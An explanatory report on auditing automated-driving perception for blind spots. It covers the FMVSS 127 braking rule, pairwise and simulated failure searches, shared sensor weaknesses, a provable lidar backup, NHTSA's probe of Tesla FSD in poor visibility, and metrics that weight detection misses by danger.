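The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024. The rule applies to cars built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In November 2024, NHTSA's amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in the test with the hidden child. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the amendment otherwise left the rule largely unchanged despite petitions from car makers. Their trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

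On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The proposal is open for public comment, and the 2029 date remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change. The headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final.

NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, partly because 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure doesn't rebut NHTSA's point, because a car can have pedestrian AEB and still perform poorly, as the CR-V and CX-5 did in the clothing experiment. But the test results could equally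 be a reason to keep the deadline, since they suggest that many new cars are still weak in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur.

### Covering combinations with few runs

FMVSS 127 leaves out some pairs of conditions, such as darkness with an approach from the left. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five factors with four levels each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, and one run of each would take over 100 days at ten runs a day.

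A pairwise design needs only 16 runs to include every pair of levels. Each cell in the example below is one run, with clothing by row and lighting by column. The cell lists the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed (both in km/h) and the crossing angle. At 90° the pedestrian walks straight across, and at larger angles they walk partly towards the car.

| | Daylight | Unlit | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
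| Black | 20, 3, 60° | 30, 8, 150° | 40, 12, 90° | 50, 5, 120° |
| White | 30, 5, 90° | 20, 12, 120° | 50, 8, 60° | 40, 3, 150° |
| Reflective jacket | 40, 8, 120° | 50, 3, 90° | 20, 5, 150° | 30, 12, 60° |
| Reflective strips | 50, 12, 150° | 40, 5, 60° | 30, 3, 120° | 20, 8, 90° |

Any two levels of different factors occur together in exactly one run. For example, a car speed of 50 km/h and a pedestrian speed of 12 km/h occur together only in the bottom left cell.

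Such pairs matter because factors can interact. In the IIHS experiment, raising the light from none to 20 lux improved the CX-5's average from 30% to 84% when the dummy wore black, but not when it wore white. A tester who varied the lighting but always dressed the dummy in black would have concluded that street lighting largely solves the problem.

A pairwise design can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose a car hits the dummy only if the dummy wears reflective strips, the road is unlit and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The 16 runs include strips on an unlit road at 40 km/h, strips in daylight at 50 km/h, and the jacket on an unlit road at 50 km/h. The car passes them all because no run combines the three conditions.

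Any three of these factors have $4^3 = 64$ combinations, and the 16 runs include only 16 of them, so the design misses three-quarters of the possible failures that depend on three factors. A 64-run design can cover them all, but it would still miss some failures that depend on four factors.

A failed run contains ten pairs of levels, and because each pair appears only once, the tester can't tell from the other runs which pair caused the failure. To find out, the tester has to repeat the failed run several times and then change one factor at a time. Passing runs are worth repeating too, because a combination that causes a collision half the time can easily pass a single run.

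### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight and use the results of earlier ones to choose the next. The search software makes small changes, called disturbances, to a scene or to the sensor data, and it receives a reward when the system fails. Without a penalty it would soon learn to blind every sensor completely, which always causes a failure but tells the developer nothing. It therefore loses reward for implausible disturbances. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$ and $p(x_t)$ its assumed probability, a typical reward is

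$$R = B + \sum_t \log p(x_t) ,$$

where $B$ is a bonus for causing a failure. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a rare disturbance costs more than a common one.

Suppose the system loses a pedestrian either in a sudden bank of dense fog, which has a probability of 0.001, or in a series of five patches of light mist, each with a probability of 0.5. The five patches have a combined probability of $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$, about thirty times that of the fog, so the search ranks the mist higher. The search returns the whole sequence of disturbances, which the developer can replay step by step.

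In *How Do We Fail?*, an early study of lidar in bad weather, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) added simulated weather to recorded lidar data and searched for likely sequences that made object tracking or path prediction fail.

The search does not estimate how often a system fails, and what counts as plausible depends on probabilities the designers chose. If they assume that fog is rare, the search will avoid fog even where the cars will drive through it every morning.

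Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for errors that look harmless in a perception score but still cause a car to crash. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and skipped the simulated sensors. Their search shifted, rotated or deleted vehicles directly in the list of detected objects.

It first hid each nearby vehicle for the whole run and noted which ones the car hit. For each of these, it searched for the shortest detection gap that still caused a collision. It then restored some of the missing detections at random, with small position errors, and kept a change only if the perception score rose and the car still broke a driving rule. A high score thus replaced the penalty for implausible disturbances.

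Sadeghi and colleagues found such failures for two planners across five scenarios, including turns at junctions. An auditor could use the middle step to set a requirement. If losing a crossing car for 0.8 seconds causes a collision in some scenario, the perception system must not have gaps that long there, whatever its average score.

The method does not show that a real detector makes these particular errors. The failures were also isolated, so a slightly different set of errors might do no harm. To establish a systematic blind spot, the auditor needs more than a single failure from a search and has to vary the sequence to see how often the failure comes back. All the other road users in the study were cars, so its results can't be applied directly to pedestrians.

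In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a fixed set of simulated conditions instead of a search. They ran five public detectors on CARLA scenes with a stop sign ahead. Fog and low sun reduced performance most, and it dropped further when bad weather coincided with a partly covered sign. FMVSS 127 excludes both fog and driving towards a low sun.

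Their test compares the distance at which the detectors recognize the sign with the distance the car needs to stop. For a speed $s$ in km/h, a reaction time $r$ in seconds and a friction coefficient $f$, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f} .$$

At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. A system that detects an object at 35 m therefore leaves enough room to stop on dry asphalt but not on wet, even if rain does not affect its sensors. A stop sign is easier to detect than a crossing pedestrian because it does not move and its shape hardly varies. The test also averages the confidence of the five detectors, which could hide a blind spot in any one of them.

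### How closely simulated sensors match real ones

A simulator calculates what each sensor would record, and it can omit an effect that causes a detection failure. If it treated reflective strips as ordinary white cloth, a simulated dummy wearing them would look much like one in white clothing. On the unlit track, the CX-5 slowed by 38% for the white clothing and not at all for the strips. Such a simulation would have missed this fault regardless of the number of runs.

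Vassilev and colleagues compared their simulated results only qualitatively with recordings from a test vehicle. Such a comparison can confirm that fog makes detection worse, but it can't measure the effect in metres.

Developers can measure the difference by running the same test on a track and in the simulator, with the same software, and comparing the distance at which the system first has a stable track of the dummy. For each condition $c$, the gap is

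$$g_c = \bar{d}_{\text{sim},c} - \bar{d}_{\text{real},c} ,$$

where each $\bar{d}$ is an average over several runs. Suppose a simulated car first tracks the dummy at 45 m in daylight and 40 m in the dark, and the real car does so at 43 m and 25 m. The daylight gap of 2 m may be no larger than the variation between real runs. The gap of 15 m in the dark is worth more than a second at 50 km/h, so a car that passes in the simulator could hit the dummy on the track.

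Comparing only passes and failures is easier because it doesn't require the car's logs, but it can be misleading. A simulated car may fail because it never detected the dummy, while the real car fails because its brakes responded late. The outcomes match even though the simulation of the car's perception is wrong.

Another approach is to copy a real detector's errors without simulating the sensors. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce how often a camera-and-lidar detector missed cars in real recordings and how far off its positions were. They checked it against recordings left out of the training and judged the match reasonably good. Such a model can only reproduce the kinds of errors in its recordings, so if no one in them wears reflective strips, it provides no basis for predicting how the detector would respond to someone who does.

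Search makes these problems worse because it favors unusual conditions, where often nobody has compared the simulator with a real sensor. Developers may then mistake a fault in the simulated fog for a fault in the car. As with rendered poses, they should therefore recreate a sample of both the failures and the safe cases on a track, since only the safe cases can show that a simulator is too optimistic.

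## Do more sensors or self-checks make up for a blind spot?

If a camera misses pedestrians against a low sun, a developer can add radar or lidar, or program the system to recognize glare and slow down or warn the driver. But either remedy can fail in the same conditions as the camera, and it then protects people much less than the number of safeguards would suggest.

### What weakens each sensor

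| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Weak | Little affected | Little affected |
| Low sun or glare | Weak | Gaps if strong light shines straight into it | Little affected |
| Fog, smoke, dust or spray | Weak | Weak | Little affected |
| Black surface | Little contrast or texture | Weak echo | Little affected |
| Glass or mirror-like surface | Shows what is behind or reflected | Measures what is behind or reflected | Stray reflections from some surfaces |
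| Person beside a large metal object | Little affected | Little affected | Strong echo can hide the weak one |

Cameras and lidars share several weaknesses because both depend on light. Radar avoids most of these, but its low resolution and clutter make objects hard to identify, and it has the trouble with crossing objects described earlier.

In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues listed weaknesses that cameras and lidar share. They used a hazard and operability study, which splits a system into parts, lists each part's properties, and combines every property with guide words such as "no", "less" and "more". Experts then work out what each combination would mean. "No reflectance", for example, describes a black object that shows no texture in a camera image and returns no echo to a lidar. Five experts identified 136 lidar hazards, each linked to one already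 listed for stereo cameras.

To measure how often the camera and lidar are impaired at the same time, the study used about 41,000 frames of public driving data from Audi. Software flagged frames in which the camera image was overexposed, underexposed or clouded by particles such as fog and spray. People then inspected the lidar points for each flagged frame. The percentages below exclude frames the software flagged by mistake.

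| Problem in the camera image | Frames | Lidar also degraded | Lidar strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 8% | 0.1% |
| Particles | 623 | 68% | 29% |
| Underexposure | 94 | 55% | 15% |

Lidar looks like a good backup for an overexposed camera but a poor one in spray, which often left gaps in its data where the road and other vehicles should have been. Many of the overexposed frames showed a bright sky with no sun in view, so they are weak evidence of how well lidar would detect a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun. The recordings also contain no night driving, where lidar has its clearest advantage, so the underexposed frames show only dark objects in daylight.

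Zendel and colleagues also put objects 2.5 m from a low-cost automotive lidar in a dark room. Retro-reflective material facing the sensor returned a tenth as many points as a plain surface. A glass jug returned about a quarter as many, and nearly all of those were wrong because the lidar had measured the wall behind the jug. Infrared lamps left gaps in the data when they shone into the lidar, but made no difference when they lit the object. Very black paint returned as many points as the plain surface, with a distance error of about 2 cm. This is weak evidence of how well the lidar would detect a black car 100 m away, since even a weak echo registers at 2.5 m, and black signs did leave gaps in the driving data.

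Retro-reflective material also caused two of the three cars in the IIHS clothing experiment to drive into the dummy without slowing. The laboratory result comes from one lidar at very short range, but it is a reason to test a lidar on road workers' clothing before relying on it to detect the workers.

### Two sensors that each miss 1%

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases ($0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$).

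Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses share a cause, such as fog. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several sensors or checks fail together. If $p$ is each sensor's miss rate and $\beta$ is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint rate is approximately

$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.11\% .$$

Both sensors miss the same person 0.108% of the time, about eleven times the rate for independent sensors, and the common cause accounts for over 90% of these joint misses. Halving the misses that each sensor makes on its own would only lower the joint rate to 0.102%. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would still leave it at about 0.1%, although three independent sensors would all miss the same person only once in a million.

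A shared condition can create this dependence even when the sensors fail independently within it. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are in fog, and each sensor misses half of those and 0.5% of the rest. Each sensor then misses about 1% of pedestrians overall. In fog, both sensors miss the same person a quarter of the time, so together they miss about 0.25% of all pedestrians. A developer who multiplied the two overall miss rates would expect about 0.01%.

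Training data, like weather, can cause different sensors to miss the same things. A camera network and a lidar network trained on the same streets may both have had too few examples of wheelchair users to learn from.

### Measuring the dependence

To measure dependence, an auditor needs each sensor's detections before fusion, scored on the same objects. Suppose 100,000 pedestrians pass a test vehicle. The camera and the lidar each miss 1,000 of them, including 108 that both miss. The lidar therefore misses 10.8% of the people the camera missed, compared with 1% of people overall. If the sensors' misses were independent, both would miss only about ten people.

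The auditor then repeats the comparison within each slice. In the fog example, the excess disappears when the auditor analyzes foggy and clear recordings separately, which identifies fog as the common cause. If an excess remains within every slice, the sensors share some other weakness that nobody has described yet.

The people whom both sensors miss are also the most likely to be missing from the ground truth, so the measured joint miss rate can be too low. The earlier calculation from overlapping detections can't correct this because it assumes that the sensors miss people independently, which is what the auditor is trying to test. Placing dummies at known positions avoids this problem.

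Zendel and colleagues inspected the lidar data in frames where the camera had a problem, but not in a matching sample where the camera image was good. They found degraded lidar data in 68% of the frames with particles, but without that baseline we can't tell whether lidar degrades more often when the camera has a problem. They also judged the quality of the lidar points, not whether a detector missed anything.

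### How fusion can discard a correct detection

The joint miss rate is the lowest miss rate a system can achieve, and it achieves this only if the fusion software acts whenever either sensor detects something. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes, and these errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger braking, the system misses 0.01% of pedestrians but has false alarms in about 2% of empty scenes. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.01% of empty scenes, but the system misses about 2% of pedestrians, twice as many as with one sensor.

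Developers require agreement to avoid false braking. The Tesla in the Delray Beach crash had such a rule for its camera and radar.

Many systems use weights instead of a strict rule. The software might give more weight to lidar for distance and to cameras for labels, which is sensible on average. A warehouse robot with those weights could still drive into a glass door. Its camera might detect the frame and handle while its lidar measured the distance to the wall 3 m behind the glass, and the software would use the lidar's distance.

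A fusion miss is an object that one sensor detected correctly but the final object list omits. An auditor can count fusion misses by comparing each sensor's detections with the final list, but only with access to the data from before fusion. A better sensor won't necessarily fix these misses.

### A simple detector with provable limits

Another way to avoid shared faults is to back up a neural network with software that works on a different principle. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues analysed a conventional lidar program whose limits they could work out mathematically. They then made it part of a complete driving system in *Perception Simplex* (2022).

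The backup detector doesn't classify the objects it detects. A car can avoid a collision without knowing whether an obstacle is a cow or a sofa, as long as it knows how far away the obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks. A backup that ignores labels would not have the problem with changing labels that Uber's software had in Tempe.

The program examines the lidar points in vertical columns, starting from a point on the road. It calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope stays near zero along a flat road and jumps at the foot of an obstacle, so the program marks a change of more than 10° as an obstacle. From the lidar's height and the angles between its beams, Bansal and colleagues derived the smallest obstacle that the program is certain to find at each distance. They simplified the result to a straight line,

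$$h \ge kx + c ,$$

where $h$ is the obstacle's height, $x$ is its distance, and $k$ and $c$ depend on the lidar. With the lidar used for a large public dataset from Waymo, an operator of driverless taxis, the smallest detectable height was below 0.5 m everywhere within 75 m.

The neural network drives the car as usual. If the backup detects an obstacle that the network has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the backup applies the brakes. For this to work, the car must be slow enough to stop within the distance $D$ at which detection is certain. With braking $a$ and a delay $L$, the highest safe speed is

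$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL .$$

In simulation, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 0.75 m high, the speed limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). That corresponds to guaranteed detection at only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The guaranteed range is much shorter because the proof has to allow for the least favourable position of the beams.

The researchers removed a vehicle in the car's path from the neural network's output and varied the starting speed and distance. The backup did as well as immediate braking below the speed limit, but led to more collisions above it.

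They also ran the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 7,565 labelled objects that posed a risk of collision, the automatic scoring counted 163 as missed. After inspecting these by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate ground-truth boxes and ten to a vehicle that the program had detected in two pieces, and concluded that the program had missed nothing. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases of their own system, and the same vehicle can count many times in successive frames. The ground truth may also lack objects that returned no lidar points.

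### What the proof assumes

The proof requires every laser beam that hits something solid to return a strong enough echo. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this fails in dust, smoke, fog and rain, and for "adversarial" objects that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. Zendel and colleagues found such failures with a glass jug and ordinary retro-reflective foil, so objects that weren't designed to fool a lidar can also cause them.

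The guarantee against collisions also covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it excludes a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. The backup would still brake for that pedestrian if it detected them in time. A person lying in the road may be only 0.3 m high, which could be too low for guaranteed detection at longer distances. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. The guarantee also sets no limit on false alarms, so a car could meet it and still brake far too often.

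Fog causes the most trouble. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that lidar range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A range of 75 m would fall to 7.5 m in haze, enough to stop from about 38 km/h under their braking assumptions, and to 0.75 m in dense fog. The program also needs at least one lidar point on the road in front of the obstacle, and the roof lidar's nearest road point is 6.7 m away. The guarantee therefore fails in dense fog unless the car has other lidars mounted lower.

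In haze, the car can keep to the right speed only if it can determine how far its lidar currently reaches. Bansal and colleagues leave that to other software. So a provable detector still depends on degradation detection, a system's own check on whether it can still detect objects well enough to operate.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-supervised system for driving on ordinary streets and motorways. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. At the same time it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognize when the cameras are performing badly and warn the driver.

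NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this system in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes the four crashes that prompted it, including one in which a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening summary. The agency has to take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

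NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed its preliminary evaluation. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that FSD did not recognize common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six additional crashes are under examination.

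The pattern looks like a common-cause failure. If the warning software depends on the same cameras as the driving software, the glare that hides a vehicle can also disrupt the check that should catch the problem. The summary doesn't describe the software in enough detail to confirm this. Alternatively, the check may have detected the glare but reacted too slowly, or Tesla may have set its threshold too high.

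A warning has to be early as well as correct. At 70 mph (31 m/s), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 117 m to stop, so the warning has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary object. A warning one second before impact would count as a success in a table of correct alerts, but it would come too late for the driver to even start braking.

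Tesla began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, so the count of nine may be too low.

Even a perfect check for poor visibility would not reveal many blind spots, because it doesn't test whether the detector has overlooked an object. If a detector misses wheelchair users in bright, clear weather, the check will trigger no warning, since nothing is wrong with the image.

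### The July 2026 request as an audit

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. It shows what a regulator with legal powers can demand to know about a perception system. The following requests bear most directly on blind spots.

| Request | What Tesla has to provide |
|---|---|
| 2 | Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and model |
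| 5 | Tests in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone |
| 7 | Which conditions the system recognizes, how long it takes to recognize them and alert the driver, and which it cannot recognize |
| 8 | Maximum distances for detection and classification, and the accuracy of relative speed, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| 9 | For each crash, the software version, the alerts, the time since the last one, and the speed at impact |
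| 14 | Why Tesla changed an alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime |
| 15 | Correct alerts, false alerts and misses of the visibility check, its threshold, and its training examples of fog, glare and dust |
| 16 | Changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any rise in misses that resulted |

Request 8 would let NHTSA compare detection distances with stopping distances. If FSD detected a stopped car at 150 m in clear air but only 60 m in glare, a driver at 70 mph could not count on it to stop in time in glare, whatever its average performance. The Tempe crash showed why it is useful to ask about detection and classification separately. Request 8 also covers the fog density or visibility range behind each figure, because without those details Tesla could satisfy the request with results from light mist.

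Request 7 requires Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognize fog or glare after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and hand over control. NHTSA can then identify which stage caused a delay. The request for conditions the system "cannot recognize" is harder to answer well, since Tesla can list only those it knows about. To find the others, someone would have to search recordings of drives on which no alert appeared.

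NHTSA's requests 14 to 16 deal with the balance between misses and false alarms. A quieter alert annoys drivers less but is easier to overlook. Tesla may have had good evidence for its 2024 change, and NHTSA asks for that evidence.

The letter has gaps as an audit. Request 2 covers total mileage but not mileage in fog or glare, so it can't yield a crash rate for those conditions. The agency's definition of reduced visibility also excludes conditions the car can clear, such as darkness with headlights and ordinary rain with wipers. But in the IIHS crash data, pedestrian AEB showed no benefit in darkness. The definition of a relevant crash is sensibly broad, though. It includes any crash in which FSD was on at any time in the preceding 15 seconds, so a crash still counts if the system hands over control just before impact.

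Most of the evidence will also come from Tesla's own tests. NHTSA asks for raw material it can check, including video, vehicle logs and ten randomly chosen training examples for each condition, but the letter describes no tests by the agency itself.

The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. One is Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to watch for fog, so a late warning does more harm.

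Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026, and failing to respond carried fines of up to $27,874 a day. No answer appears to be public, but Tesla may have sent one, since companies can ask NHTSA to keep submissions confidential. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, still describes the case as an engineering analysis.

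On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which lack permanently attached steering wheels and pedals. Nobody can respond to a warning by taking the wheel, so the car has to detect degradation early enough to slow or stop by itself. NHTSA has opened a separate inquiry into how Tesla certified these vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

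### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk gave for relying on cameras. He said that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information, and that cameras and neural networks should be able to drive because people drive with eyes and brains.

The argument about noise is stronger than its critics usually admit. If a radar reports a stopped car under every bridge, the software must either brake for nothing or ignore the radar, and if it learns to ignore the radar, the extra sensor adds little. This is a reason to avoid a poor radar or a poor fusion rule, but it doesn't show that a good radar would be useless when the camera is blinded, which is when an independent measurement helps most.

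The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Drivers manage with eyes alone, but they also crash in fog and low sun. When they can't see, they usually know it and can slow down. NHTSA's findings suggest that FSD has been unreliable at detecting and responding to poor visibility.

Tesla also announced "direct photon counting" in an April 2025 earnings call, which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. That could be true if the camera's sensor records useful detail that ordinary image processing discards. Fog is a harder case because much of the light from an object never reaches the camera. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the feature or in which cars, and it requested the test results in its July letter.

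Jalopnik's writer argues that a car should use any available technology that perceives better than people do, and that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. The second claim holds much more for radar than for lidar, given the results in spray and the estimated loss of range in fog. Bansal and colleagues chose lidar because its distance errors grow in proportion to distance, while a stereo camera's grow with the square of distance. Zendel and colleagues, who work on combining lidar with cameras, warn that adding lidar won't completely solve a camera's problems.

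The strongest argument for several sensors is therefore that they can fail in different conditions, which for fog and glare means pairing cameras with radar. The nine crashes show the danger of having no second source when the cameras degrade and the warning comes late. They don't prove that radar would have prevented any of them, and the car in Delray Beach had radar.

One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras and has asked for everything connected with it. The contents are not public, and Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow situation.

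Tesla could provide evidence on whether radar makes up for cameras' blind spots. It sold cars with working radars and later turned them off with an update, so it may have recordings of the same car models driving in fog and glare with both cameras and radar on. Tesla could run these recordings through its current camera software and count the vehicles that the radar tracked and the cameras missed. It would also have to count the radar's false alarms on the same drives, since those were its reason for removing the radar. Comparing crash rates before and after the update would be misleading because the camera software changed too.

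## Which misses matter, and how much testing shows they are rare?

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its software misses two people. One is standing in the car's path 15 m ahead, about one second away. The other is on the pavement 80 m ahead, and the software has nearly six seconds to detect them before the car gets there.

A plain detection rate counts missing a close person the same as missing a distant one, which can rank systems in the wrong order. In a hypothetical test with 10 people close ahead and 90 farther away, system A misses eight of the distant people and system B misses three of the close ones. B has the better detection rate, 97% against 92%. If each close person counts ten times as much as a distant one, A scores 96% and B scores 84%. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so researchers have tried to base the weights on something measurable.

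### Distance, time and braking

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups existing measures of criticality by what they use. Time to collision divides the distance to an object by the closing speed. Distance-based measures treat an object as critical if it is closer than, for example, the braking distance. Reachability measures check whether the car and the object could both reach the same place within a few seconds, given each one's acceleration limits.

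Newer metrics combine several factors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a formal safety distance and requires more accurate bounding boxes near the vehicle. *EPSM* (2025) combines time to collision with how severe the collision would be.

A distant miss can still matter if it lasts. A person missed on the pavement 80 m away may step into the road and be 15 m ahead of the car less than five seconds later. If a systematic blind spot caused the miss at 80 m, it will probably still cause one at 15 m. An auditor should therefore follow each object through the whole encounter and score the worst moment.

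Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this by calculating how hard the car would have to brake for the object it missed. For an object moving at constant speed, the braking needed is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)} ,$$

where $R$ is the distance, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $t_r$ the system's reaction time. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary person 15 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h requires 8.9 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. At 80 m the figure is 1.3 m/s², which is gentle braking. The score for a miss is the highest value reached while the miss lasts.

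A separate score for false alarms adds up the unnecessary braking over time. In one recording, a phantom object stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but the total loss of speed came to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

Kaul and colleagues tested three public detection systems on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Between 21% and 24% of the cars that each system missed would have required braking of at least 4 m/s². But the check for possible collisions ignores lanes, so about 90% of these cars were never in the test car's path, and half were more than 20 m to the side. Only about 2% of the missed cars both met the braking threshold and were in the test car's path at some point. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their scores for finding failures worth examining, but not for safety certification.

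A stricter filter could keep only objects already in the car's lane. It would remove most of the irrelevant misses, but it would have ignored the pedestrian in Tempe until she was nearly in front of the car.

### The effect on the planned path

An auditor can also measure how much an error changes what the car would do, instead of calculating the danger from physics. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle paths to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. For each moment up to four seconds ahead, this planner gives the probability that the car will be in each nearby 30 cm square.

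They run the planner once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detector's output $o$. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how far apart the two predictions are:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t}\sum_{x} p_t(x \mid o^*)\,\log\frac{p_t(x \mid o^*)}{p_t(x \mid o)} ,$$

where $x$ is a square and $t$ a future moment. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

A simplified planner with only two options shows how the score works. Given the true objects, the planner has an 80% chance of stopping and a 20% chance of driving on. If the detector misses the person in the road, the chance of stopping drops to 10%, and the score is $0.8\ln 8 + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.9) \approx 1.36$. If the detector misses the person on the pavement, the chance of stopping might drop only to 78%, and the score is about 0.001.

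Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of detection errors that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked differently. In 79% of 730 responses, the error people judged more dangerous was the one PKL ranked as worse. The participants were paid online workers, and the researchers doubted that all of them understood the task. The study also measured only people's intuitions about danger and did not test whether the errors lead to crashes.

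PKL can hide a blind spot, which is a bigger concern for an audit. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to the entries in a public nuScenes detection contest.

| Detector | Average precision, all scenes | Average precision, night | PKL, all scenes | PKL, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah (lidar) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| MEGVII (lidar) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
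| MonoDIS (camera) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.22 |

At night, all three detectors scored much worse on average precision but better on PKL. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. On an empty road, the planner will choose the same path whether or not the detector works. Guo and colleagues also report the median over all frames to reduce the influence of outliers, but those outliers may be the misses an auditor is looking for. An auditor who uses PKL should calculate it separately for each slice and list the worst cases.

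Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, criticize PKL for measuring the change in the car's path rather than the consequences. A car that swerves widely around a cone that isn't there may do no harm, while a car that slightly misjudges a real cone's position may barely change its path and hit the cone. Their own score measures how much an error weakens the planner's preference for the correct action.

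The two scores differ for a car travelling at 14 m/s that limits its braking to 4 m/s² and so needs about 30 m to stop. PKL rates a missed obstacle as worse the closer it is. Li and Yang's score is worst for an obstacle at 30 m, because detecting it would barely have prevented the collision, while at 20 m the car would hit it anyway. Their score helps auditors find the misses that decide whether a crash happens, but closer misses still matter because braking for an obstacle 20 m away would cut the impact speed to roughly 9 m/s.

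### If the planner changes, so does the score

A planner-based score depends on the planner as well as the detector. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true objects in the cameras' view, and one drove successfully in 89.7% of the test situations and the other in 56.8%. Many of the weaker planner's failures are therefore not caused by detection errors.

Different planners partly agree about which errors matter. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared how two planners ranked the moments when detection quality affected both, and found rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.81. This comparison used a statistical profile of detection errors. With a real detector's output, one planner responded at too few moments to compare the two.

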